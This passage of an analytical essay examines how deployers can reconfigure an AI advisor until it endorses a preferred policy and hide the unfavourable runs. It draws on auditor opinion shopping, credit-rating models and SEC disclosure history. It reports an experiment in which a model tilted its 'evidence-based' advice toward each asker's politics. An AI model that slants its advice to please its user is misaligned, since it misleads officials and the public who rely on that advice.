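# Preventing deployers from tuning AI advisors until they endorse a chosen policy

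## What shopping for an endorsement means

Opinion shopping means looking for an auditor, lawyer or other expert who will give the opinion the client already wants. The phrase is used mostly in corporate accounting, where a company that dislikes its auditor's view of the accounts can look for another firm with a more favorable one. Governments have at times done much the same with their lawyers. The people who run an AI system don't need to find another advisor, because they can alter the system until its answer changes.

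Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system whether to close its rural clinics, and the answer is no. An official rewrites the system's instructions to put more weight on the budget deficit and asks again, but the answer is still no. After several more rewrites, the answer is yes. The minister tells parliament that an AI analysis supports the closures, and nobody outside the ministry hears about the earlier answers.

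The ministry here is a deployer, meaning that it uses an AI system and decides how to set it up. The system is its AI advisor, meaning that the ministry uses the system's answer as a reason for a decision or to defend one.

### Audit opinions

Publicly traded companies must have an outside accounting firm audit their yearly financial statements. The audit ends in an opinion, a short published judgement on whether the statements give a fair picture of the company under accepted accounting rules. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the auditing standards. Under PCAOB's *AS 3101*, an auditor can give an unqualified, or "clean", opinion after auditing to the board's standards and concluding that the statements as a whole are fair in all material respects.

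PCAOB's *AS 3105* covers the alternatives to an unqualified opinion. A qualified opinion means the financial statements are fair except for a particular matter, which the auditor must explain. An adverse opinion means they are not fair. A disclaimer means the auditor expresses no opinion, generally for lack of information. A qualified opinion must contain the word "except" or "exception", because a phrase like "subject to" is not forceful enough. When a client significantly restricts what the auditor may examine, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

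A going-concern opinion is an auditor's published doubt that a company can stay in business. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2415*, accountants assume a company will survive unless significant information contradicts this, usually that the company cannot pay its debts on time. The auditor assesses whether there is "substantial doubt" about the company's survival over a limited period, which the Center for Audit Quality, a US body for the auditing profession, gives as no more than one year past the date of the annual statements. In US practice, the auditor normally states the doubt in an extra paragraph, and the rest of the opinion can still be clean.

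Companies try hard to avoid that paragraph. According to the European Corporate Governance Institute's research summary *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, earlier studies found that markets react badly to opinions that include it and that executives suffer too. Qualified opinions have similar effects. Rietberg (1988), in *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping*, pointed out that managers often own shares or options in their company, so a poor opinion costs them money personally, and that it can also lower the company's credit rating and deter investors.

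### Legal opinions, and why officials want backing

A formal legal opinion is a lawyer's written conclusion about what the law permits. A government can get one from its law officers (the Attorney General in Britain, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in the United States), from lawyers inside a department, or from private counsel. By long custom, US agencies treat an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel as settling the question within the executive branch. A private lawyer's opinion has no such authority, though a minister may still find it useful against critics. Neither binds a court. Legal opinions, like audit opinions, come in grades. A lawyer may conclude that a plan is lawful, that it is unlawful, or that there is a reasonable argument for it. A government that publishes only the conclusion can make it seem that the lawyer firmly judged the plan lawful when the lawyer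 found only a reasonable argument for it.

Officials who would balk at a doubtful order will often carry it out once a lawyer has given a favourable opinion. If they are later sued or prosecuted, their reliance on that advice can help to show good faith.

An AI endorsement plausibly offers a weaker version of the same things. It can make a decision look more legitimate by making it seem reasoned rather than merely political. A department defending itself in court could cite the analysis as a sign that it had weighed the evidence. And if the closures go badly, the minister can put some of the blame on the AI's advice. This is an inference from how officials use lawyers and other experts, and there is much less evidence for it than there is about company managers, whose losses from a bad opinion show up in share prices. Politicians do at least describe AI in these terms. Sweden's prime minister,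 Ulf Kristersson, has said that he uses ChatGPT for a "second opinion" (Tavares 2025, *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*). *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines for officials from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, calls for care in any chatbot use that might affect "how you justify a recommendation".

All these benefits depend on the audience believing that the advisor could have answered otherwise. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) likewise says that investors who doubt an auditor's independence will draw little confidence from the auditor's opinion. An endorsement is valuable because the client did not control it, which gives the client a motive to control it secretly.

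### Opinion shopping among auditors

In a 1988 rule on changes of auditor, the SEC defined opinion shopping as "the search for an auditor willing to support a proposed accounting ..." that would help the company meet its reporting objectives, even though the treatment "might frustrate reliable reporting" (Federal Register, 1988). Two features of this definition carry over well to AI. It is based on the client's search and what the client was searching for, and it includes searches for approval of one convenient way of booking a transaction as well as searches for a clean opinion.

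Rietberg gives the example of a manufacturer with a promising new technology that will cost money for years before it earns any. To keep the spending out of its own accounts, the manufacturer sets up a subsidiary, sells the subsidiary's stock to outsiders and lends it the research money, while keeping a dominant position on its board. The manufacturer's auditors object that this is form over substance and insist on combining the two companies' accounts. The manufacturer consults another firm, which is willing to accept separate accounts. The original auditors still refuse and warn that they will qualify their opinion, so the manufacturer replaces them.

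Companies often change auditors for reasons unrelated to opinion shopping. Rietberg uses "auditor shopping" for the search for more competent or cheaper service, and he concedes that a company can use this motive as cover for opinion shopping. He also describes companies that use their power over fees to sway their existing auditor without changing firms. This practice is the closer match for AI. The manufacturer at least had to dismiss its auditor, which regulators and investors can see, but they can't see an auditor give way in private. The final opinion also doesn't show readers how client and auditor negotiated over it. Rietberg noted that very few published opinions were qualified, and thought the likely reason was that the two usually kept negotiating until the auditor could fairly give a clean one.

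### What a deployer can change

An AI system's answer depends on several choices besides the question. The choices the deployer can make form the system's configuration.

| Part of the configuration | What it is | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The trained network that produces the text. Two versions may answer one question differently. | The developer trains it. The deployer picks it, and can sometimes train it further. |
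| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question, often unseen by readers of the answer. | The deployer, within the developer's limits. |
| Question wording | What the user types, including any background or stated preference. | The user, though some tools supply a template. |
| Supplied documents | Files or search results that go in with the question. | The user for uploads; the deployer for any database the tool searches. |
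| Sampling settings | A model builds its text by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, from a weighted list. Settings such as "temperature" control how often a less likely candidate comes up. | The deployer, where the developer leaves them open. |
| Number of runs | How many times somebody asks. Because of the random draw, identical questions can bring different answers. | Anyone with access. |

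The developer is the company that trained the model, and the user is the person typing. In government, the developer, deployer and user are often three separate parties. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes two such tools. Redbox, which the UK government was winding down by October 2025, was a "wrapper" around models from outside companies, including OpenAI. Switzerland's GovGPT runs on Meta's Llama model. In both cases, a company trained the model, a government body was responsible for the tool, and an official supplied the question. The official who quotes the answer may not know what the system prompt contains.

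The documents a deployer supplies deserve particular suspicion. If the ministry removes a study of ambulance travel times from the file before asking about clinics, it is acting like a company that keeps its auditor out of the warehouse. The auditor knows about the restriction and should ordinarily decline to give an opinion, but a model given an incomplete file may have no sign that anything is missing.

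Developers influence how readily a model goes along with its user. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory research note, proposes wording for the document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. The model would advise rather than decide, disagree openly when the stakes are high, and not just validate what the user already thinks. It would still help with a plan it had argued against, short of real harm, because the decision belongs to the user. In one sample dialogue, an executive asks how to present a safety team's minimal allocation of computing power. The model objects, then suggests an honest framing. That seems reasonable for an advisor, but it does little about shopping, because the executive can use the framing and leave out the objection.

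### Telling shopping apart from ordinary work

Configuration shopping means trying several configurations of an AI advisor and presenting only an answer that supports a chosen policy. To an outsider, it can look like several other activities, most of them harmless and some of them good practice.

Suppose the ministry discovers that somebody uploaded clinic data for the wrong region. It replaces the file and asks again, and the answer changes from no to yes. This is repair, not shopping for an endorsement. The SEC's 1988 rule made a similar allowance for auditors. An early difference of opinion based on incomplete facts does not count as a "disagreement" if further facts later resolve it. But if the auditor leaves or is dismissed before then, the company must report the difference.

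Repairing an advisor can still become shopping for an endorsement, and the hard cases are probably of this kind. Almost any setup has faults. A ministry that looks for them only after an unwelcome answer, and stops once it gets a welcome one, will make a series of defensible corrections that all push the advisor toward the answer it wants. A useful check is whether the ministry would have made the same correction if the first answer had been yes.

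Seeking a real second opinion differs from shopping for an endorsement. The SEC accepted that companies may have valid reasons to consult another accountant, and that some do so routinely on complex issues, and it did not want to interfere. The case for asking more than once is stronger for AI advisors, because small changes in wording can shift an answer in ways that no user would predict. AlgorithmWatch therefore supports the advice in German federal guidelines that officials should try multiple prompts on any given question. If an official tries five phrasings and reports that three answers favoured closure and two opposed it, the reader learns something useful about how firm the advice is. An official who ran the same five queries but reported only the three answers in favour would be shopping for an endorsement.

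A single leading prompt can slant an answer without any shopping for an endorsement. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to draft replies to two imaginary emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a centre-left German politician and one from that of a centre-right politician. Both emails asked for an evidence-based view and promised to acknowledge uncertainty. The model wrote to the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and to the centre-right office that it favoured caution about regulation. It gave its confidence as medium both times. Each email also set out its office's worries, so it is unclear whether those or the politicians' names changed the replies. AlgorithmWatch also found cases in which similar changes had no such effect. Still, an official could write either email in good faith, get a slanted answer on the first try, and never know it. The advice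 would be defective, and a reader who saw the prompt would have some chance of spotting the slant, but the official would not have searched for a favourable answer or discarded any others.

A deployer shops for an endorsement when the answer a configuration gives influences the decision to choose it, and the deployer hides this from the reader. The ministry in the hypothetical did both, since it searched for a configuration that endorsed its policy and hid the failures. An open search is at worst a clumsy way of exploring a question. Hiding a configuration that was chosen without regard to its answers, such as a system prompt the ministry settled before asking anything, is a failure of transparency and may well mislead, but it is a different problem with different remedies.

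Motive is not part of the test. An official may sincerely believe that each rewrite improved the instructions, but the official still selected the final yes. It also doesn't matter whether one person did all the selecting. A minister who tells staff to come back when the analysis is ready may only ever see the favourable version. The team that runs the tool might adjust its system prompt until answers on government policy come out supportive, and then every official who uses it gets a yes on the first attempt without having done anything wrong. In both cases, the choice of configuration depended on its answers, and the public did not know.

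If the ministry published its final prompt in full, Parliament could run it again and get the same yes without learning that earlier versions had produced a string of noes. To judge the search, Parliament would need a run log, which is a record of every configuration tried and every answer received. The closures might still be the right policy, but the yes is poor evidence for them, because even a system that mostly answers no can be expected to answer yes at least once if it is asked enough times.

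## What theory predicts when unfavourable answers stay hidden

How many times is enough depends on how often the system answers yes. Let p be the chance that one attempt produces an endorsement, and assume for now that attempts are independent, so that one answer has no bearing on the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one endorsement is therefore

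1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the health ministry's AI advisor endorses the clinic closures one time in five, the ministry has a 67% chance of getting at least one endorsement in five attempts and a 99% chance in twenty. If the advisor endorses them only one time in twenty, the ministry needs 14 attempts for a better than even chance and 59 for a 95% chance.

### How much a published yes is worth

A yes from the advisor should persuade Parliament only if the ministry would have had trouble getting one for a bad policy. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a yes should change Parliament's belief. Suppose Parliament initially thinks the closures are as likely to be good as bad, a prior of 0.5. The advisor endorses good policies with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.2. If the ministry asks once and reports the answer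 whatever it is, a yes raises Parliament's belief that the closures are good to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80.

Now suppose the ministry asks up to five times, stops at the first yes and publishes only that answer. A good policy is almost certain to be endorsed (1 − 0.2^5 = 0.9997), but a bad one is endorsed with probability 0.67. Parliament's belief that the policy is good should therefore be 0.9997 / (0.9997 + 0.67), or about 0.60. With up to twenty attempts, a bad policy is endorsed 99% of the time, so a yes is almost no evidence that the policy is good.

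If Parliament learns that exactly one of five attempts endorsed the closures, its belief that they are good policy should fall sharply. A good policy produces that record with probability 5 × 0.8 × 0.2^4 = 0.0064, and a bad one with probability 5 × 0.2 × 0.8^4 = 0.41. The full record is therefore strong evidence against the closures, even though it includes the yes that the minister quoted in support.

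| What Parliament knows | Belief that the policy is good |
|---|---|
| One attempt, which endorsed | 0.80 |
| An endorsement after one refusal | 0.50 |
| An endorsement after two refusals | 0.20 |
| One endorsement in five attempts | 0.015 |
| An endorsement from up to 5 hidden attempts | 0.60 |
| An endorsement from up to 20 hidden attempts | 0.50 |

Secrecy also hurts ministries that don't shop for answers. If Parliament thinks that half of all ministries ask once and the other half ask up to twenty times, it should put the probability that any published yes is correct at about 0.60. For a ministry that asked only once, the probability should be 0.80, but the ministry can't prove that it asked once without a record.

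### Correlated attempts and cheap ones

Independence is a strong assumption for AI. Configurations of one model share most of their training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If every configuration gave the same answer, a yes would have a 0.80 probability of being correct however many times the ministry had asked. Suppose instead that all configurations agree on half of all questions and answer independently on the other half. A yes from up to five hidden attempts then has a 0.67 probability of being correct, and further attempts never lower that below 0.60.

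Correlation therefore gives some protection against shopping, but it also makes an honest record less informative. Five yeses from independent advisors of this quality would raise belief to 0.999. If the five configurations always agree, their yeses would raise it only to 0.80, the same as a single yes. A ministry could run one prompt fifty times, publish every answer, and still mislead Parliament by presenting them as fifty independent opinions.

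Officials can also improve on random search by reading each refusal and rewriting the instructions to address the objection, so that p rises with each attempt. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in equal steps over five attempts, the chance of at least one yes is 93%, compared with 67% if p stays at 0.2. Controlled tests have measured how far AI answers move under such changes.

The other big difference from auditing is cost. If each attempt costs c and has probability p of producing an endorsement worth B to the client, another attempt pays as long as pB is greater than c, and the client can expect to need 1/p attempts. A new auditor has to learn the business, and the change attracts attention, so c is high and few companies can try many firms. An AI run may cost a few cents. Even at ten cents a run, an answer that turns up one time in a thousand would cost about $100 to find. Readers of an AI endorsement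 therefore can't assume that the client made only a few attempts, as readers of an audit opinion reasonably can.

### Shopping for credit ratings

Economists have worked out the effects of hidden answers most fully for credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower, or issuer, usually pays for the rating and can often see a preliminary one before deciding whether to publish.

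In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp assume that rating agencies are honest and right on average but make errors. Issuers see several ratings and publish the highest, and investors don't adjust for this selection. When a bond is simple, the agencies nearly agree, so shopping gains the issuer little. When it is complex, the ratings differ more, and the highest is likely to be well above the truth. If the errors follow a bell curve, the higher of two ratings is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the highest of five by 1.16. So published ratings can be inflated even if no agency is biased, and competition increases the inflation by giving issuers more agencies to try. Having investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias, but each investor would rather let others pay, and the market for ratings might collapse.

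The theory's claim about complexity has held up better than its claim about gullible investors. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (2019) found that shopping effects in corporate bonds were strongest among complex bonds, but also that investors demanded higher yields on bonds with inflated ratings. Complexity probably matters in much the same way for AI advisors. Reasonable analyses differ on whether to close rural clinics, so an official has more to gain from asking again about that than about a question with a clear answer.

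Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, asked whether issuers would still shop for ratings if investors weren't gullible. In their model, an issuer wants to fund a project and at first knows no more about its quality than investors do. It can buy ratings from two agencies, one after the other. The agencies report truthfully but sometimes make mistakes. The issuer then chooses which ratings to publish and sells the project to investors, who understand its incentives and price it accordingly.

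If investors can see which ratings the issuer bought, hiding one is pointless. They assume that any missing rating is bad, so issuers publish the good ones, which confirms the assumption about the rest. Economists call this unravelling. Because of it, a rule requiring issuers to reveal only their contacts with agencies would lead them to publish the ratings too.

If issuers can contact rating agencies in secret, investors can't tell whether an issuer with a single good rating stopped there or bought a second rating and hid it. Issuers can't credibly promise to stop, because the option to hide a bad result makes a second rating worth more to them than to society. In one of the paper's numerical examples, 40% of projects are good, each rating is right 90% of the time, and an issuer with one good rating buys a second with probability 0.68. Taken at face value, a single good rating would imply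 a 14% chance of failure, but allowing for hidden ratings raises that to 29%. Investors still break even, because they pay less. But issuers go ahead with some projects they expect to lose money, and issuers that have nothing to hide have to sell for too little.

The parallel for AI would be a trustworthy count of how many times a ministry runs its advisor. If the ministry had to disclose five runs but published only one endorsement, an alert Parliament would assume that the other four answers were unfavourable. The count is useless, though, if officials can also run the advisor off the record.

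Higher fees also discourage shopping in this model. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a 2008 settlement in which New York's attorney general required the three major agencies to charge for preliminary ratings, and they conclude that upfront fees reduce the incentive to shop but do not remove it. The agencies have reason to prefer secrecy, since an issuer will pay more for a rating that it can hide. In 2009 the SEC proposed making issuers disclose preliminary ratings, but it did not adopt the rule.

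### When the supply of answers has no limit

In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, issuers would disclose all their ratings without any rule if ratings cost nothing. Everybody would know that the issuer had collected both ratings, so a missing one would look bad. This argument depends on a short list of possible ratings that everybody knows, so it offers little reassurance about AI, even though attempts there cost almost nothing. A ministry can invent configurations indefinitely, and nobody would expect it to publish them all.

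A model in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) is closer to this situation. A sender sees N pieces of genuine evidence and can show a reader at most K of them, and the reader knows both numbers. If K stays fixed while N grows, the amount the reader can learn eventually falls to zero, because the sender can find K favourable items whatever the truth is. Requiring the sender to show exactly K items then does almost nothing, since the sender would show K anyway. Raising K helps in theory, as long as readers can absorb the extra evidence. Cutting N has mixed effects. A moderately larger pool can make a weak selection more revealing, because a sender who had plenty to choose from and still shows poor evidence probably has a poor case.

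The same paper tested the model on 414 students. Each sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, along with N lettered balls drawn from it. Senders earned more when the receiver was more confident that the urn was red. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. A receiver who saw an A should have put the chance of red at 0.82 if that was the only ball drawn, but at about 0.50 if a purely self-interested sender had picked it from fifty. Fifty draws from even the yellow urn include at least one A more than 99% of the time.

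Receivers guessed 0.82 and 0.64 on average. They understood that selection had weakened the evidence but did not discount it enough. Part of the gap was reasonable, because a minority of senders held back evidence that would have misled. Even allowing for senders' actual behaviour, guesses in the fifty-ball version were about ten percentage points too high. These students also knew exactly how many balls the sender had seen and had many rounds of practice, advantages that members of the public reading a ministry's press release lack.

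Receivers were also too generous when senders showed nothing. Unravelling depends on readers treating silence as bad news, so a rule that reveals only the number of attempts would probably work less well with real readers than with the investors in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model.

### When secrecy can help

This doesn't mean every test should be public. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a regulator who must decide whether to keep a product, such as a drug, on the market. The manufacturer can run free tests until a deadline. Both would withdraw the drug if they knew it was unsafe, but the regulator wants more assurance of safety than the manufacturer does. A test may settle whether the drug is safe, and the lack of a clear result is mild evidence that it is unsafe.

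When the regulator can watch the tests, the company may stop early, because further inconclusive results could lead the regulator to withdraw a drug that the company would still keep. Private testing removes that risk. The company can keep testing and stay quiet about inconclusive results, but it reports proof of danger, because it then wants the drug withdrawn too. Both sides gain from secrecy if the regulator initially favours keeping the drug and their standards for withdrawing it are far apart. If their standards are close, the company would have tested fully even while watched, so secrecy only lets it hide results that the regulator would have acted on.

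This is a serious argument against making officials publish every idle query. An official who would drop the closures on learning that patients would die should be free to look for that answer, but might not if the opposition immediately saw every run. Herresthal finds that the best arrangement can be partial disclosure, in which the regulator sees only some of the results, as often as possible without discouraging the company from testing.

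The argument doesn't extend to an official who wants the closures whatever the facts, because Herresthal shows that neither side gains from hidden testing when the agent is like that. The company in her model also has only two options, to disclose everything it found or to say nothing. Configuration shopping adds a third, showing the one favourable answer and omitting the rest.

### Good reasons to switch, or to keep a biased advisor

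A client may also know something that its advisor doesn't. *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement* (Dye, 1991) shows that if a company and its auditor have the same information and can convey it through the accounts, the company generally never replaces the auditor. If the company knows more and the accounts reflect only what the auditor knows, replacement becomes more likely as the company's information gets better and the auditor's gets worse. For example, a company about to win a large contract may have good reason to think its auditor is too pessimistic, and switching can then bring the published opinion closer to the truth. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (Chen, Francis and Hou, 2019) found signs of this motive in US company data.

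Private knowledge is a weaker defence for someone who tries several AI configurations and picks the answer they like. If the ministry knows something the model doesn't, it has no need to hide the first answer, because it can add the fact to the file, ask again and publish both the fact and the earlier answer.

Even if companies get more favourable opinions after switching auditors, that doesn't prove they shopped for them. *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching* models a tender in which the current auditor knows how difficult the client is to audit and a rival bidder does not. The rival tends to win the difficult clients because it underestimates the job, an example of the "winner's curse". Auditors are also more likely to approve a difficult client's favourable report by mistake. In the model, companies that switch therefore get more favourable reports on average, even without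 shopping for them.

The political scientist Randall Calvert, in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), defended consulting an advisor with a known bias. An official who has nearly decided on a policy gets more use from an advisor that leans towards it than from an even-handed one. Suppose the official is 90% sure that the policy is good and will go ahead unless that confidence falls below 50%. A no from the even-handed advisor in the earlier example lowers it only to 69%, so the official goes ahead whatever the advisor says. Now suppose the advisor leans towards the policy, endorsing 99% of good policies and 60% of bad ones. Its yes means little, but its rare no lowers the official's confidence to 18% and stops the plan.

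However, all of that value comes from the advisor's unfavourable answers, which a deployer who shops for approval discards. The public sees only the friendly advisor's yes, which would raise a prior of 0.5 to just 0.62. Calvert's argument supports using a sympathetic AI system as a private check on one's own plans, but it gives almost no support to quoting the system afterwards.

### What the evidence should show

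If these models are right, shopping should be most common where competent advisors disagree and another attempt is easy and private. Borderline companies should therefore shop more than healthy or hopeless ones. Deployers of AI advisors should shop mostly on contested policy questions, and only if changing the configuration changes the answer. If a model's answer hardly changes across configurations, shopping can't explain the endorsement.

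Whether companies survive after switching auditors should help show why they switched. On Dye's account, companies that escape a going-concern opinion by switching should survive at least as often as similar companies that kept their auditors. If managers are only shopping for a better opinion, the companies that switch should fail more often. A favourable report alone is consistent with both explanations and with the winner's curse.

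Rules that reveal every contact with an advisor should do more than rules that reveal only the final advisor, and they should work best when readers are attentive and expert. Forced rotation should have mixed results, since clients can no longer choose when to change advisor but may still choose the successor. It may also destroy information. In the model of *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2019), investors learn something from a company's free decision to keep or replace its auditor, so audit reports are less informative under mandatory rotation.

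The most direct test for AI advisors would compare run logs with what officials publish. If officials are shopping for favourable answers, endorsements should make up a larger share of the answers they quote than of the answers they received.

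## The rules on changing auditors and seeking second opinions

Sangiorgi and Spatt's model of credit ratings implies that a regulator should make clients reveal every advisor they contact. US auditing rules have never required this. Since 1971 the SEC has made companies report a change of auditor. In the 1980s it considered making them report every firm they consulted, but required them to report only consultations with the firm they went on to hire.

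### From 1971 to 1988

George O. May, head of the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, gave a speech about opinion shopping as early as 1926, according to Rietberg. Rietberg's history of the SEC's response starts in 1974 with Accounting Series Release 165, but the release itself (reprinted in SEC 1976) dates the first duty to 1971. From then on, a company that changed its main auditor had to report this on Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular filings. It also had to disclose any disagreement in the previous 18 months that could have led the auditor to mention the matter in its report. The SEC wanted to discourage companies from changing auditors to get more favourable accounting. This kind of notice is a change report, a public statement that a client has replaced its advisor, meant to help outsiders work out why.

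The same volume describes a case from before the rule. In July 1968 National Student Marketing Corporation's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and its law firm both quit after events made them doubt what management was telling them. The company approached another large audit firm, Peat Marwick, which asked Andersen whether there was any professional reason to refuse the job. On its lawyers' advice, Andersen wrote back that there was none. Peat Marwick didn't ask why Andersen had left. That autumn, preliminary figures showed a loss of about $220,000, until management produced $1.76 million of extra revenue, nearly all of it from supposed oral commitments. The company published accounts that included this revenue, and wrote off more than three-quarters of it the following year.

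Release 165, adopted in December 1974, closed several gaps in the 1971 rule. Under that rule, only the hiring of a new auditor triggered a report, so a serious disagreement could go undisclosed for a long time. The SEC made the old auditor's departure a trigger as well, and extended the period covered to the last two fiscal years plus the time since. It also clarified that companies must describe disagreements they had settled to the auditor's satisfaction, because some had reported only that they had no unresolved disagreements.

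The boldest requirement applied when a company changed auditors after a disagreement and then booked a similar transaction in a way the old auditor had rejected. If the amounts were material, a note to the accounts had to show the effect of using the old auditor's method. Seamons (1974) explained the proposal in *Disclosure of Auditor-Client Relationships*, a memo to an SEC commissioner. The official behind it believed that companies that switched after a disagreement mostly wanted the new auditor's lower standards, and that the note would deny them the benefit. Seamons also conceded that most of the proposals were meant to give auditors more leverage over management, and that some SEC staff doubted whether disclosure rules should be used for that. The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) still contained a version of the note requirement for small companies.

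Compliance was poor. According to Rietberg, the SEC was complaining by 1978 about companies that reported no disagreements when their former auditors' letters said there had been some. Two enforcement cases in the mid-1980s made the problem hard to ignore. Broadview Financial Corporation tried four of the eight largest accounting firms, besides its own auditor, before it found a firm that would accept how it accounted for certain real estate deals. The SEC alleged this accounting overstated income by about $4 million. In the other case, two savings and loan companies replaced their auditors with a firm that let them defer losses to future years. The SEC barred two of the firm's partners from work involving SEC-registered companies for three years, and banned a third from auditing or advising public companies at all.

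In July 1985 the SEC asked for comments on several possible rules. The strictest would have made a company report every time it asked another accountant for an opinion on an accounting issue, even if it kept its auditor. A milder version would have applied only when a company changed auditors. The responses were overwhelmingly negative, and the strictest version was the least popular.

The SEC proposed narrower amendments in June 1987 and adopted them the following April. Accounts of the reform give different dates, partly because the SEC (1988) announced the adoption in its news digest on April 14, the Federal Register printed the rule on April 20, and the rule took effect on May 20. The final rule left out a proposed requirement that companies disclose consultations with other accountants whose views differed materially from the new auditor's.

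### A change report today

Rietberg's manufacturer wanted to keep a research subsidiary out of its accounts. Suppose it dismissed its objecting auditors today and hired the firm that had agreed to separate accounts.

The manufacturer would have to report the dismissal within four business days, under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K. The short deadline is meant to stop companies from delaying bad news. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a law firm's checklist, says a company can't wait to report the dismissal in its annual report, even if that is due within days. Hiring the new firm is a separate event to report, though one form can cover both if they happen close together. Item 304 of the SEC's Regulation S-K sets out what the report must contain.

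In the report, the company must first say who ended the relationship, though no item requires it to give its reasons. Cooley advises companies to use the rule's own words, "resigned", "dismissed" or "declined to stand for reelection", rather than vague ones like "parted ways". An auditor that resigns may have stopped trusting management, and one that is dismissed may have refused to approve something. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the company must also say whether its audit committee or board recommended or approved the change, which helps show whether managers acted alone.

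The company must also disclose any adverse opinion, disclaimer or qualification in the old auditor's reports for the past two years, so that readers can see whether it dropped an auditor that had just given it a bad report. This requirement probably matters most for going-concern opinions. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) treats accounts with an adverse opinion, a disclaimer or an "except for" qualification as failing its filing requirements, with rare exceptions, so companies have to resolve most such problems before they file. It does accept an otherwise clean report with a going-concern paragraph, and SEC staff guidance (2011) confirms that the company must disclose that paragraph when it changes auditors.

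The item on disagreements would hurt the manufacturer most. It covers disputes over accounting principles, disclosure or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if they had not been resolved. It applies up to the day the auditor leaves, and a company that had no disagreements must say so. The text adopted in 1988, which Rietberg quotes, includes differences resolved to the old auditor's satisfaction, so Cooley's description of a disagreement as an "unresolved" difference is too narrow. The manufacturer would therefore have to report the dispute even if it had given in and combined the accounts before dismissing the auditors. It would also have to say whether it had authorised them to answer their successor's questions in full, which helps to prevent another National Student Marketing.

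The company must also report some of the auditor's warnings that didn't lead to a disagreement. For example, the auditor may have said that it could no longer rely on what management told it, or that it needed to expand the audit significantly. The company must report a warning of a "material weakness" in its financial controls even if it fixed the weakness before the auditor left, but it doesn't have to report a lesser "significant deficiency" by itself.

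The item aimed most directly at opinion shopping covers earlier consultations with the new auditor. If the manufacturer asked the new firm about the subsidiary during the last two fiscal years or since, it must describe the issue and the firm's answer. If it also consulted the old auditor, it must describe that auditor's view too. Many companies can report that they had no such consultations. For example, a company whose audit committee had hired PricewaterhouseCoopers said in a 2008 report, reproduced by the legal education publisher PLI, that it had not consulted the firm on any of the listed matters.

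Finally, the company must show its account to the old auditor and ask for a letter to the SEC saying whether the auditor agrees with it. The company files the letter with its report, and if the auditor refuses to write one, Cooley says, the company must disclose that too. This is the main check on the company's honesty, since the old auditor knows what happened and no longer depends on the client for fees. These letters exposed the false denials in the 1970s. But an auditor that has lost a client has little to gain from a public quarrel. The SEC suggested in 1985, in a passage Rietberg cites, that some accountants explain away the loss of a client to avoid ill will.

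### Direct notice from the auditor

The letter also depends on the company filing a report. In March 1988 the SEC's chief accountant, Edmund Coulson, asked the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US body, to consider having auditors that had resigned or been dismissed alert the SEC if they knew that the company had missed the deadline for the report or the letter.

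The AICPA (1988) replied on June 2 that auditors should report every departure or none. Selective reporting would make hundreds of firms responsible for policing their former clients' filings. Former clients might also sue auditors for defamation if they reported, and shareholders might sue them for negligence if they didn't. The AICPA thought such suits would nearly always fail but would still be expensive. It had therefore asked its SEC Practice Section, a voluntary group of firms with public clients, to consider making members notify the SEC whenever they stopped auditing a registered company. Auditors would not have to describe the circumstances.

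Four days later, Coulson (1988) told the SEC's chairman in *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants* that he would have preferred a rule for all auditors. The section's members audited over 90% of registered companies but made up less than half of the accounting firms that practised before the SEC. He added that Congress was still interested and that one congressman might propose a law.

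The Practice Section went on to adopt a notification rule, which gave member firms five business days to confirm to a former client, with a copy to the SEC, that the relationship had ended. The PCAOB later kept the rule for firms that had belonged to the section. The notice makes it harder for a company to hide a change of auditor, but it does not disclose the reason for the change.

### Second opinions on accounting questions

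The accounting profession adopted its own rule for accountants who give second opinions, Statement on Auditing Standards 50, in 1986, while the SEC was still considering what to do. An amended version is now the PCAOB's *AS 6105*. It applies when a company asks an outside accountant how accounting principles apply to a particular transaction, or what type of audit opinion its accounts might receive.

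Before answering, the outside accountant should consult the company's current auditor. The accountant explains to management why this is necessary, asks for permission, and asks management to authorise the auditor to respond fully. The auditor may then be able to explain

- what the transaction involves, in substance as well as form;
- how the company has treated similar transactions before;
- whether management disputes the auditor's recommended method; and
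- whether the auditor has already reached a different conclusion.

This makes it hard for a company to get a second opinion by leaving out awkward facts, or by hiding that its own auditor has already said no. The outside accountant can still disagree with the auditor. A written opinion should state the facts and assumptions behind it, and that different facts might change the answer. It is for the company's use only, so investors don't normally see it.

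For much the same reason, under the standard, accountants should not write reports on hypothetical transactions. If a question doesn't name a company, the accountant cannot find out whether an auditor has already answered it differently.

A company can still refuse permission. The standard does not specify what the accountant should do then, but the refusal would at least be a warning.

### Changing experts in an English court

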